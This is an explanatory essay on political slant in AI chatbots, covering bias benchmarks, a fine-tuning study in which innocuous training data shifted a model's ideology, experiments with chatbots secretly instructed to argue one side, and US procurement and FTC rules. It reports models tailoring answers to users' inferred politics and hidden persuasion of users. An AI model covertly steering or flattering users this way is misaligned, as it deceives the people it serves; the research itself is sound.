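In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six newer chatbots and sorted their answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments, and just one answer gave only right-leaning ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers.

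Most of the topics in that account are policies, such as a single-payer health system and higher taxes on the wealthy. A chatbot could favour both and still attribute the earnings gap mainly to skills. The Decoder also notes that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer is not always biased.

### Arguing either side on request

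Anthropic got a much more favourable result in November 2025. It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made similar requests from opposing political viewpoints, such as an essay for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the model had answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Even-handedness scores ranged from 66% to 97%.

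Four companies had models in both Anthropic's test and the Washington Post's.

| Company | Even-handed pairs in Anthropic's test | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
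| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab | not tested | 50% (Arya) |

The two tests rank those four companies in the same order and differ only in how large a problem they show. I wouldn't give the matching order much weight, because two unrelated rankings of four companies would match one time in 24, the tests used different versions of the models, and the top three scores in Anthropic's test are nearly tied.

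A Claude model graded Claude's answers, which might make a reader suspicious of the test. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 92% of the time, more than the 85% agreement Anthropic found among human graders. Claude also ran with a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, though Gemini still came top.

Anthropic also measured how often each model's answers acknowledged the other side. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%. So a model could score 94% for even-handedness while most of its answers contained no counterargument, which means the score doesn't measure how balanced a single answer is. Leaving out counterarguments is reasonable when a user has asked for a persuasive essay.

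A high average can also hide a model's weak topics, which could include explanations of racial gaps. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how political answers change with the language of the prompt, classed 14.5% of its pairs as not even-handed, and every model did worst on the same few topics.

In October 2025, OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias in its models. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative, and scored answers partly on whether they emphasised one perspective where several were legitimate. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias.

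That last figure is hard to compare with the Post's 80%, because most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, one biased answer in 10,000 overall would mean one in 100 among the political ones. OpenAI also looked for particular faults, such as a model stating political opinions as its own, whereas the Post counted any answer that gave arguments from only one side.

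MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, rejected the suggestion that bias appears mainly when prompts are emotionally charged, saying that its neutral prompts had drawn biased answers. One of its prompts required a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown, followed by an explanation. The wording is calm, but a chatbot that follows it can't say that both parties share the blame.

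### Why the tests disagree

Most of the disagreement arises because paired prompts test how evenly a chatbot argues each side on request, while other tests measure which explanation it gives by default. Suppose 100 users ask a chatbot for an essay blaming the earnings gap on institutions, another 100 ask for one blaming skills and choices, and the essays are equally good. Another 100 users simply ask why the gap exists, and every answer opens with institutions. This chatbot would get a perfect score on paired prompts even though its default is entirely one-sided. The same would be true if all 100 answers opened with skills.

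Forcing chatbots to choose an answer also affects the results. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) examined one model and found that its freely written answers were balanced, while its internal signals leaned slightly Republican. It suggests that other researchers found a left lean partly because they made models agree or disagree with fixed statements, which leaves no room to hedge. That may explain the results of political quizzes, but it can't explain the Post's results, because the chatbots it tested were free to present both sides, and Gemini nearly always did.

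A model may also respond to who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave models ordinary audit questions and asked them which answer the person asking wanted. On average, the models named the Democratic-sounding answer 75% of the time and the Republican-sounding one 11% of the time. The lean that auditors find may therefore come partly from models tailoring their answers to the kind of person who asks such questions, though a model's report of what an asker wants doesn't prove that this shaped its answer. A user who asks a plain question gets the left-leaning answer either way. The finding matters more to a developer, who might do better to train the model not to guess at users' politics than to train it on more conservative arguments.

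The kind of task can even reverse the ranking of models by slant. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models with neutrally worded writing requests on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. Other OpenAI models looked the most slanted to American readers and to the Post, but the one tested here mostly wrote neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of the issues. Grok mostly wrote in favour of the proposal on 50 issues, and DeepSeek's model did so on 38. No model mostly wrote against any of the proposals.

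The Swedish proposals came from both left and right, so the supportive texts seem to reflect agreeableness more than ideology, although the choice and wording of the proposals may also have contributed. Chatbots could be similarly agreeable about explanations. A user who asks for help writing about how zoning holds down Black wages will probably get an essay saying that it does, and a user who suggests family structure as the cause will probably get an essay supporting that instead. Neither essay would show which explanation the chatbot gives by default.

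A chatbot's assurance that its answer is balanced is weak evidence that it is, so asking the models won't resolve any of this. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models gave much the same answers by default as when researchers told them to be centrists, yet those answers were left-wing and libertarian when scored statement by statement on a political quiz.

### How a frame spreads in training

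A developer could change how a chatbot explains racial gaps without training it on the subject. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) demonstrated this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* with 200 questions about economics. They had Claude Opus 4 write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each question in dry academic prose, with no mention of parties or politicians. They then fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and tested the copies on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment.

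Another model scored the political lean of every response from 0 to 1, with higher scores further left. The researchers measured the change as

Δ = (average score after fine-tuning) − (average score before).

| Training answers | Number | Average change on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning practical business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
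| Left-leaning practical business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice in systemic terms | 50 | +0.152 |

The shift extended to explanations of disparities. When the researchers asked the copy trained on right-leaning economics "What do you think about Black people?", its answer attributed the remaining gaps mainly to "differences in acquired skills and preferences rather than ongoing discrimination", though the question had not mentioned gaps. The part about skills resembles what the economists Derek Neal and William Johnson concluded from their data on young workers, but the answer presented a disputed estimate as settled and did not address how the skills came to differ.

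Some answers were much worse. When asked about Charles Murray's work, a copy trained on the same right-leaning economics in a chattier style claimed that genes account for 70% to 80% of the gap between Black and white IQ scores, which no genetic study has established. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning copy argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it. The researchers used leading questions to get these answers, so the answers indicate what the training made possible rather than what an ordinary user would see.

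The workplace answers are the most relevant to the structural lens because they recast individual problems in systemic or structural terms. They gave advice on matters such as hiring, performance reviews and conflicts between colleagues. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 50 of them moved its answers on unrelated subjects left almost as far as fine-tuning it on 200 left-leaning economics answers did. A company that fine-tuned a model on its human resources guidance could plausibly change the model's answers about crime without noticing.

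It is less clear that the systemic wording caused the shift. The workplace answers also took the affected employee's side and used the language of legal compliance, and Graham and colleagues did not train a matching copy on advice that treated the same problems as individual ones. They also measured political lean rather than how often the model cited institutions. A model trained to explain office disputes systemically would plausibly explain the earnings gap that way too, but this still needs to be tested.

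Putting examples in a prompt had a weaker effect than training on them. When the researchers gave the original model five of the right-leaning answers as examples, it took on most of the intended slant on economics but little of it on most other subjects. So a developer who tests a dataset by prompting may underestimate what training on it will do.

When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general assistant data and trained again, the shifts shrank, though unevenly. The left-leaning copy kept about half its shift, which remained statistically significant in all ten political and social categories, while the right-leaning copy's shift remained significant in only two. In Google's smaller Gemma-3 model, the original economics answers produced changes of only −0.04 and +0.09. Developers train chatbots on far larger and more varied sets, so this experiment shows how a frame can spread,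 but not that today's defaults arose this way.

Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. GPT-4.1 may have started out left of centre, or Claude's version of balanced economics may lean right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and any developer who tried to train a chatbot to explain the earnings gap neutrally would face the same ambiguity.

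### A test of which causes come first

A direct test could borrow from several of these studies. For writing the questions, it could follow *IssueBench* (2025), which took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests from real conversations with chatbots and phrased each issue in three ways, giving 2,490,576 prompts. The test could replace the issues with disparities. The earnings question would then appear in requests for a school essay, a briefing note or a quick answer, sometimes in neutral wording and sometimes with a hint about the cause. Only the neutral versions would measure the default, while the others would show how easily a user can shift it. Varying the wording is essential because *Clash of Languages* found that rephrasing a request in the same language could produce quite different answers.

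The list of disparities should go beyond the ones Americans usually argue about, and could include boys' lower grades at school, men's shorter lives and the high average earnings of Indian Americans. If a chatbot attributed the Black-white earnings gap to institutions but boys' grades to boys' behaviour, its answers would reflect a political habit rather than a general preference for structural explanations.

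Coders with different politics would then mark every cause in each answer as structural, individual or neither. They would need a careful definition of "structural", because counting every mention of racism as structural would include the prejudice of individual managers. For each answer, they would record which kind of cause came first, whether the answer treated the other causes as mere consequences of it, and whether it left out structural or individual causes.

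Researchers could measure overall emphasis by adapting a scale from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). In that paper, a grader reads one left-wing and one right-wing text and places the chatbot's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5. The adapted scale would run from a purely structural explanation of a gap to a purely individual explanation of the same gap. A score of 3 would put the answer halfway between them, which is right only if the evidence is evenly divided.

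Asking about many disparities matters more than repeating each question many times. Suppose a tester asks about 20 disparities 20 times each, and 60% of the 400 answers lead with a structural cause. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. But if the chatbot leads with the same kind of cause every time it gets the same question, the tester has only 20 independent observations, and the margin is about 21 points.

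The resulting rate would still need a standard of comparison, because leading with structural causes is correct when the evidence supports it. Researchers who favour different explanations could first sort the 20 disparities by which causes the evidence supports. Suppose they agreed that structural causes should come first for nine, that other causes should come first for four, and that seven are unsettled. A chatbot that led with structural causes on 18 would be wrong on at least two of the four, while one that did so on only three would be wrong on at least six of the nine.

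## How a one-sided answer can look neutral, and what it does to readers

A chatbot can slant an answer through its wording, definitions and choice of objections, even if all its facts are true, so counting which causes come first catches only some of the ways an answer can take a side. In experiments, openly one-sided chatbots have changed people's opinions considerably, but arguments inserted into everyday conversations have barely changed them. Few experiments have tested anything as subtle as the order of causes in an answer about earnings.

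### Two answers that take a side

This answer to "Why do Black Americans earn less than white Americans?" gives only structural causes:

> Black Americans earn less than white Americans because of systemic racism. Until the 1960s, employers and unions barred Black workers from many occupations, and federal officials recommended deed restrictions that kept Black families out of white neighbourhoods. Those families had less to pass on, and their grandchildren are still worse off as a result. Employers still discriminate. When researchers sent large companies more than 83,000 applications, those with distinctively Black names got fewer replies. Because of these barriers, the typical Black full-time employee earns about 80 cents for every dollar that a white one earns. Some people blame laziness, but they ignore this history.

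This one gives only individual causes:

> Black Americans earn less than white Americans because of differences in education and skills. White Americans more often hold a bachelor's degree, and they score higher on average on reading and maths tests. Skills explain most of the gap. In a well-known study of young men with jobs, Black men earned 22% less than white men overall, but only 7% less than equally qualified white men. Black families faced challenges in the past, but federal law has banned racial discrimination in hiring since the 1960s. People of any race who finish their education and stay in work tend to earn more. Some people think every employer is racist, but they ignore this progress.

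The figures and historical facts in both answers are accurate, and researchers have defended some version of each opening sentence. Both answers use the same devices.

| Device | Structural answer | Individual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out causes | No test scores or schooling | No current discrimination, and no reason why skills differ |
| Order and length | Exclusion comes first and takes up nearly all the space | Skills come first, and exclusion gets half a sentence |
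| Loaded or euphemistic words | "Paying the price" | "Faced challenges" |
| Causal verbs stronger than the evidence | "Drive" | "Explain" |
| A contested definition treated as settled | "Systemic racism" | "Equally qualified" |
| A weak objection | "Laziness" | "Every employer is racist" |

The omissions probably matter most, because each answer leaves out the other's best evidence. They are also the hardest device to spot, since readers can see a loaded word but won't notice a missing study unless they already know about it.

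The causal verbs come closest to making the answers false. "Drive" suggests that researchers know how much past exclusion and current discrimination add to today's gap, which they don't. "Explain" is more misleading because it has two meanings. Economists say that test scores "explain" part of a gap if the gap shrinks among people with equal scores. Many readers will take this to mean that low scores are the root cause and will not ask what caused them.

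Mild words aren't always neutral. "Barred" is strong, but it accurately describes what employers and unions did, whereas "faced challenges" leaves out both the act and the people responsible. "Paying the price" adds feeling but no information.

A single term can change how people respond. *How the term “white privilege” affects participation, polarization, and content* reports two experiments that used a question about renaming college buildings. When the question used the term "racial inequality", supporters of renaming outnumbered opponents by 3.5 to 1 in one experiment and 1.9 to 1 in the other. When it used "white privilege" instead, the two sides were equal in both experiments. The "white privilege" wording also drew more low-quality replies from both white and non-white people. But white people were less likely to reply to it, so the wording may have changed who answered as well as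 what they thought.

The definitions are harder to judge because neither answer states them. In the individual answer, "equally qualified" means with the same test score. Lang and Manove found that Black men had more schooling than white men with the same score, so a reader who counts schooling as a qualification would see a larger unexplained gap. In the structural answer, "systemic racism" covers past laws, inherited wealth and the conduct of today's employers, and a reader might accept the term for one of these but not the others.

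A weak objection can be worse than none, because readers may think they have heard the other side. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire found that people who read a weakened attack on one of their beliefs, together with a rebuttal, were better at resisting stronger attacks later. Someone who has read that the alternative explanation to systemic racism is "laziness" may later dismiss the research on test scores.

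### Checking an answer for slant

A reader can catch some of this by swapping the groups and keeping the facts the same. The individual answer puts "only" before the 7% gap between Black and white men with equal scores. The reader can ask whether the writer would have used "only" if white men had earned 7% less. In the structural answer, the writer concludes from fewer replies to Black names that employers discriminate. A writer who would want more evidence to conclude the same from fewer replies to white names is applying a double standard.

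A developer can run this check with invented data. Suppose a fictional company pays one group 20% less than another, and the lower-paid group has lower test scores and gets fewer replies to its applications. In half of the prompts, the lower-paid group is Black and the other is white. The other half swaps the labels. If the model mostly blames the employer in one version and the test scores in the other, the data can't explain the difference. Some difference may still be reasonable, because American history makes discrimination against Black workers the more likely explanation before anyone looks at the data. The developer has to decide how much difference that history justifies.

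The Ideological Turing Test, which Anthropic applies to Claude, catches weak objections. In economist Bryan Caplan's original 2011 version, people pass if supporters of an opposing view mistake them for one of their own. Both sample answers fail the test in their last sentence. Neal and Johnson attributed most of the gap to skills, and their argument did not involve laziness. Haslanger's structural explanation of women's lower pay starts with a couple who have no prejudices about gender roles.

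To test a chatbot this way, a developer could mix its descriptions of a view with descriptions by people who hold it, and ask other supporters to tell them apart. If the supporters are only guessing, they should get about half right, and with 200 judgements, any score between 43% and 57% would be consistent with guessing. But a chatbot could pass this test and still give the view only a single line at the end of its answer. The test also doesn't show whether the view is correct, only whether its supporters recognise the description.

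The hardest check is to ask which missing fact would change the reader's conclusion. The structural answer leaves out such a fact, which is how much the wage gap shrinks among men with equal test scores. The individual answer leaves out the lower reply rate for Black names on matched applications. It also doesn't mention that the 7% covers only men with jobs, and that the gap Neal and Johnson found grows when men without work are included.

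Developers could ask people who disagree with an answer to list the facts it omits, then test how much each fact changes readers' views. Suppose readers of the individual answer attribute 10% of the gap to current discrimination on average, and 25% after learning about the matched applications. That is a large change, so the fact probably belonged in the answer. But a shocking anecdote might move readers just as far, so someone who knows the research still has to judge whether each fact should change readers' minds.

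### What biased chatbots do to opinions

A biased chatbot can change people's opinions within a few messages. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss little-known political topics with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They secretly instructed the model to take a liberal position, a conservative position or neither. Democrats moved towards whichever side the model took on topics that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, in which couples accept stricter conditions for divorce. The odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative version as for those who used the neutral one.

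On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one had already moved people in both parties to the left. A change in readers' opinions therefore does not prove that an answer was slanted, since some people may change their minds just by learning what a policy is.

The participants also played a mayor dividing a budget among four services. On average, Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5 points.

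The biased versions did this mostly through emphasis. All three versions used persuasion techniques such as repetition and appeals to authority about equally often, but the conservative version stressed the safety of citizens and the liberal one stressed a more equitable society. Only 54% of the people who used a biased version recognised the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected people, though the sample was too small to rule that out.

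The result is good evidence that emphasis can affect decisions, but these models had instructions to take a side, and the researchers measured only immediate effects. Newer models are also persuasive when researchers tell them to be. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven recent models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. A long conversation may not be necessary, since Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that tailoring a message to the reader, or letting the reader discuss it with the AI, was much more persuasive than one generic message.

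Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

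Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person would move from the 50th percentile to about the 51st after the hidden arguments and about the 64th after the open conversation. When Velez and colleagues treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote, the hidden arguments shifted it by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

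The effect was small partly because the hidden arguments seldom reached anyone. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity can't be the only reason. People whose earlier conversations had the most openings to raise it received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

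Hidden persuasion was also bad for the provider, because people exposed to it rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

These results are reassuring about the risk of a company slipping propaganda into conversations about other things. They are less informative about a slanted answer to the earnings question, because there the user has already raised the subject. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, which is closer to that case, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, they instructed the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health, not to volunteer any harms, and to feature sources that supported the benefits. For others, they instructed it to give both sides roughly equal weight.

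In the survey taken during the pilot, people who got the one-sided version were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03 about nine weeks after the pilot ended. Their belief that scientists agree social media is harmful recovered more slowly and was still about 0.1 lower after eight weeks. This is only one of five survey questions, but it suggests that a one-sided answer about earnings might leave readers mistaken about what economists agree on, even after its effect on their opinions has faded.

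A chatbot that merely lists institutions or skills first would probably move readers less than one instructed to leave out the other side. But none of these experiments changed only the order of causes or measured what people believed about why groups differ. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using chatbots that all lean the same way. And the comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, so any effect of its ordinary default would have been the same in every group and would not have appeared in the results.

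### Suggestions that people write with

Writing assistants influence people less obviously, because users can reject every suggestion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

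*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which users' opinions again moved towards the assistant's. According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, the assistant influenced people more than similar suggestions in static text did, so the effect doesn't come only from reading one-sided material. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that most users described the biased suggestions as reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

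*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes writers who accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Similarly, a student using a chatbot to write an essay on the earnings gap could check every sentence, keep only the true ones, and still end up with an essay that leaves out either test scores or discrimination.

Knowing that an AI wrote something doesn't seem to make people more sceptical of it. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to an opposing message when they thought it came from an AI instead of a person. This openness gives a slanted answer more influence,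 but it may also lead people to consider a good answer that they would ignore from a political opponent.

### What structural explanations do to readers

A structural explanation can change what readers think the members of a group are like. Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo (2018), in *The Development of Structural Thinking about Social Categories*, told 67 adults and 89 young children about a school with separate classrooms for girls and boys. The girls mostly play Yellow-Ball, and the boys mostly play Green-Ball. Pupils throw a pebble towards two buckets, and the one it lands in decides which game they play. In one version, the buckets are the same size, which suggests that girls are aiming for yellow. In the other, the yellow bucket is bigger in the girls' classroom, and the green bucket is bigger in the boys'.

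People who heard about the unequal buckets more often gave a structural explanation, although three- and four-year-olds still tended to say that girls like Yellow-Ball. The researchers then asked what a girl would play after moving to the boys' classroom. People of all ages were more likely to expect her to switch games if the buckets were unequal, and the difference was very large among adults (d = 2.00). A reader who learns that a rule produces a gap may likewise see the gap as easier to change. But real gaps seldom have a cause as visible as a bucket, so a chatbot's answer would probably have a smaller effect.

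Participants rated "Because Suzy is a girl" about equally good as an explanation in both versions. *Structural thinking about social categories* (2020) found a similar ambiguity in general statements about groups. "She earns less because she is Black" could therefore refer to how employers treat her or to something about her, and a chatbot should say which it means.

Vasilyeva and colleagues speculate that structural explanations could reduce prejudice, but they did not test this. As a reason for caution, they cite the finding that people who believe social conditions permanently shape a person's character tend to be as prejudiced as people who believe in inborn differences. The explanation "Poor schools left Black workers without skills" could encourage that belief. "Many firms fill jobs through referrals" is less likely to, because it attributes the problem to a practice that firms could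 change.

*Black Poverty Leads White Americans to Blame Racial Inequality on Black Americans* describes an experiment in which 1,036 white Americans imagined visiting a place with many Black residents. Those who imagined that many of the residents were poor became more likely to blame Black Americans for racial inequality. A chatbot that gives the size of the earnings gap between Black and white Americans without explaining its causes might have a similar effect on some readers.

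But structural explanations can also make people less sympathetic. The psychologist Erin Cooley and colleagues showed this in two experiments with 1,189 people, reported in *Complex intersections of race and class* (2019). Naked Capitalism's *Lessons about White Privilege, Social Liberal Backlash, and Trump 2.0* (2019) reproduces the materials. Participants read a short lesson about white privilege, with examples such as never having to speak for everyone of one's race. They then read about Kevin, a New Yorker who had grown up poor, was on welfare and had been in and out of jail. Some read that Kevin was white and others that he was Black.

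In the second experiment, a comparison group did not get the lesson. Cooley describes the results in VICE's *The Disturbing Thing I Learned Studying White Privilege and Liberals*. The lesson made social liberals less sympathetic to the white Kevin and more likely to blame him for his poverty, without making them more sympathetic to the Black Kevin. Conservatives had little sympathy for either man, with or without the lesson. Liberals who took the lesson were still at least as sympathetic to the white Kevin as conservatives were.

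Cooley thinks these liberals reasoned that a man who is poor despite the advantages of being white must have something wrong with him. If so, a structural explanation for one group led them to an individual explanation for another. The lesson covered race but not class, an omission that Adolph Reed and Walter Benn Michaels object to in discussions of disparities. A chatbot could reduce the risk by mentioning that many white Americans are poor too, and that a shortage of well-paid jobs affects people of every race.

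The finding needs more support before anyone relies on it. No direct replication seems to have been published, and when researchers retested 274 findings from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, only about 55% replicated. A related claim, that signs of racial progress make some white people see more bias against their own group, failed all three replications listed in FORRT's *Racial Progress as Threat to the Status Hierarchy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. A list of white people's advantages is also quite different from an explanation of why a group earns less.

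Other results are more favourable to such lessons. *Liberals perceive more racism than conservatives when police shoot Black men* (2019), by Cooley's team, found that a privilege lesson led people of all political views to see more racism in police violence against Black men. Few participants were strongly conservative, according to PsyPost's *White privilege lessons alter perceptions of racism*. Seeing more racism is more accurate only where racism was involved, so the result doesn't show that the lesson improved anyone's judgement. Portland Psychotherapy's *Does Talking About White Privilege Backfire?* (2026) describes a study in which direct language about white privilege caused no backlash among white students at one university, though the researchers measured only immediate attitudes.

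In two experiments with about 1,600 white Americans, drawing attention to the racial pattern of inequality lowered support for policies to reduce economic inequality, while explaining its structural causes raised support. The effects were clear only when the researchers combined the two experiments. When readers support a policy more, that does not mean they understand the inequality better, and someone who opposes the policy would not count the added support as a benefit.

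Sympathetic accounts of disadvantage can have another drawback. *When seeing stigma creates paternalism* reports that learning about a group's disadvantages can make its members seem less competent. Its first experiment compared white Americans who thought about a Black person's difficulties with others who thought about that person's resilience. A structural answer about earnings could include what Black Americans have done about disadvantage as well as what has happened to them. For example, Emma DeGraffenreid and her colleagues went to court over the layoffs at General Motors.

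## Who should decide: companies, users and US law

Companies make most of the decisions about which causes a chatbot puts first, and users rarely see them. Since July 2025 the US government has tried to influence these decisions, first as a customer and later as a consumer-protection regulator. Its critics, including free-speech groups and free-market think tanks, object mostly to its role as a regulator. Another option is to let users, or the businesses that build products on a model, choose the lens.

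### What the executive order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. In it he describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts AI. His broad definition of DEI covers suppressing facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent each race or sex, and discriminating. It also covers the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

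None of Trump's examples involves a model explaining why one group is poorer than another. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made such images for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The order's binding part is narrower than the definition. Federal agencies may buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into outputs unless those judgements are "prompted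 by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

A student who asks for a critical race theorist's account of the earnings gap has clearly prompted it. "Readily accessible" is vaguer, but Trump told his budget office to let vendors meet the requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A vendor that published a policy of putting structural explanations first might comply, but it might also fail because the ban on manipulating answers in favour of dogmas has no exception for judgments that are prompted or readily accessible.

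Trump also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. The order could still affect ordinary users, because a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody than to train a separate one for the government.

### Contract terms and disclosures

The budget office's director turned the principles into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor pays for removing the model.

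Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (often called a model card), user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency can also ask for the system prompt, a description of the content filters, the results of bias tests, and a list of any changes the developer made to comply with state or foreign rules, particularly if the public will use the chatbot. Vought is especially interested in instructions about what a model should do when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. The research on the earnings gap fits that description. He tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

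Vought restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". He doesn't define what counts as a dogma or set a passing score for neutrality, so each agency has to judge for itself. His one example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. Like Anthropic's paired prompts, it doesn't measure which causes a chatbot puts first by default.

The disclosures go to the agency, and Vought doesn't require anyone to publish them. A person who asks a government website's chatbot about the earnings gap may never see the instructions behind the answer. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

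### Hidden steering as deception

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, extended the argument to chatbots that anyone can use. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that companies market their systems as accurate and useful, and the draft, as TechFreedom (2026) quotes it, treats truth and accuracy as "implicit objectives" of many requests. On this view, a company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal misleads its customers.

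One of the FTC's examples comes close to structural bias analysis. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes a passage about a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". A company that secretly trained its chatbot to exaggerate past exclusion would fit that description, and the same reasoning would apply if it secretly trained the chatbot to deny current discrimination.

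The theory is about intent. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC generally excludes "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. A company can also avoid liability by telling customers what its model aims for, but the notice must be prominent enough to change what they expect, so fine print doesn't count. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that a company could still sell a "woke" chatbot if it didn't represent the chatbot as anything else.

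The FTC also used the proposal to challenge Colorado's AI act against "algorithmic discrimination", which was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block the act, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex. A federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement in April, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports, and the state enacted a revised version in May. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that the regulations at the centre of the dispute were already gone when the FTC acted. But the FTC also objects to the revised act, because it thinks companies will alter their models' outputs to avoid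 liability for discriminatory results when customers use them.

For example, a vendor might sell software that predicts which applicants will stay longest in a job. Commuting distance improves the prediction but also screens out Black applicants who live further away. If the vendor drops commuting distance to avoid liability, the software predicts slightly less accurately. The employer who bought it would want to know that, which supports the FTC's position. But the vendor can drop the variable and tell the employer, which would satisfy both Colorado and the FTC. The two laws would conflict only if Colorado prohibited the vendor from telling anyone.

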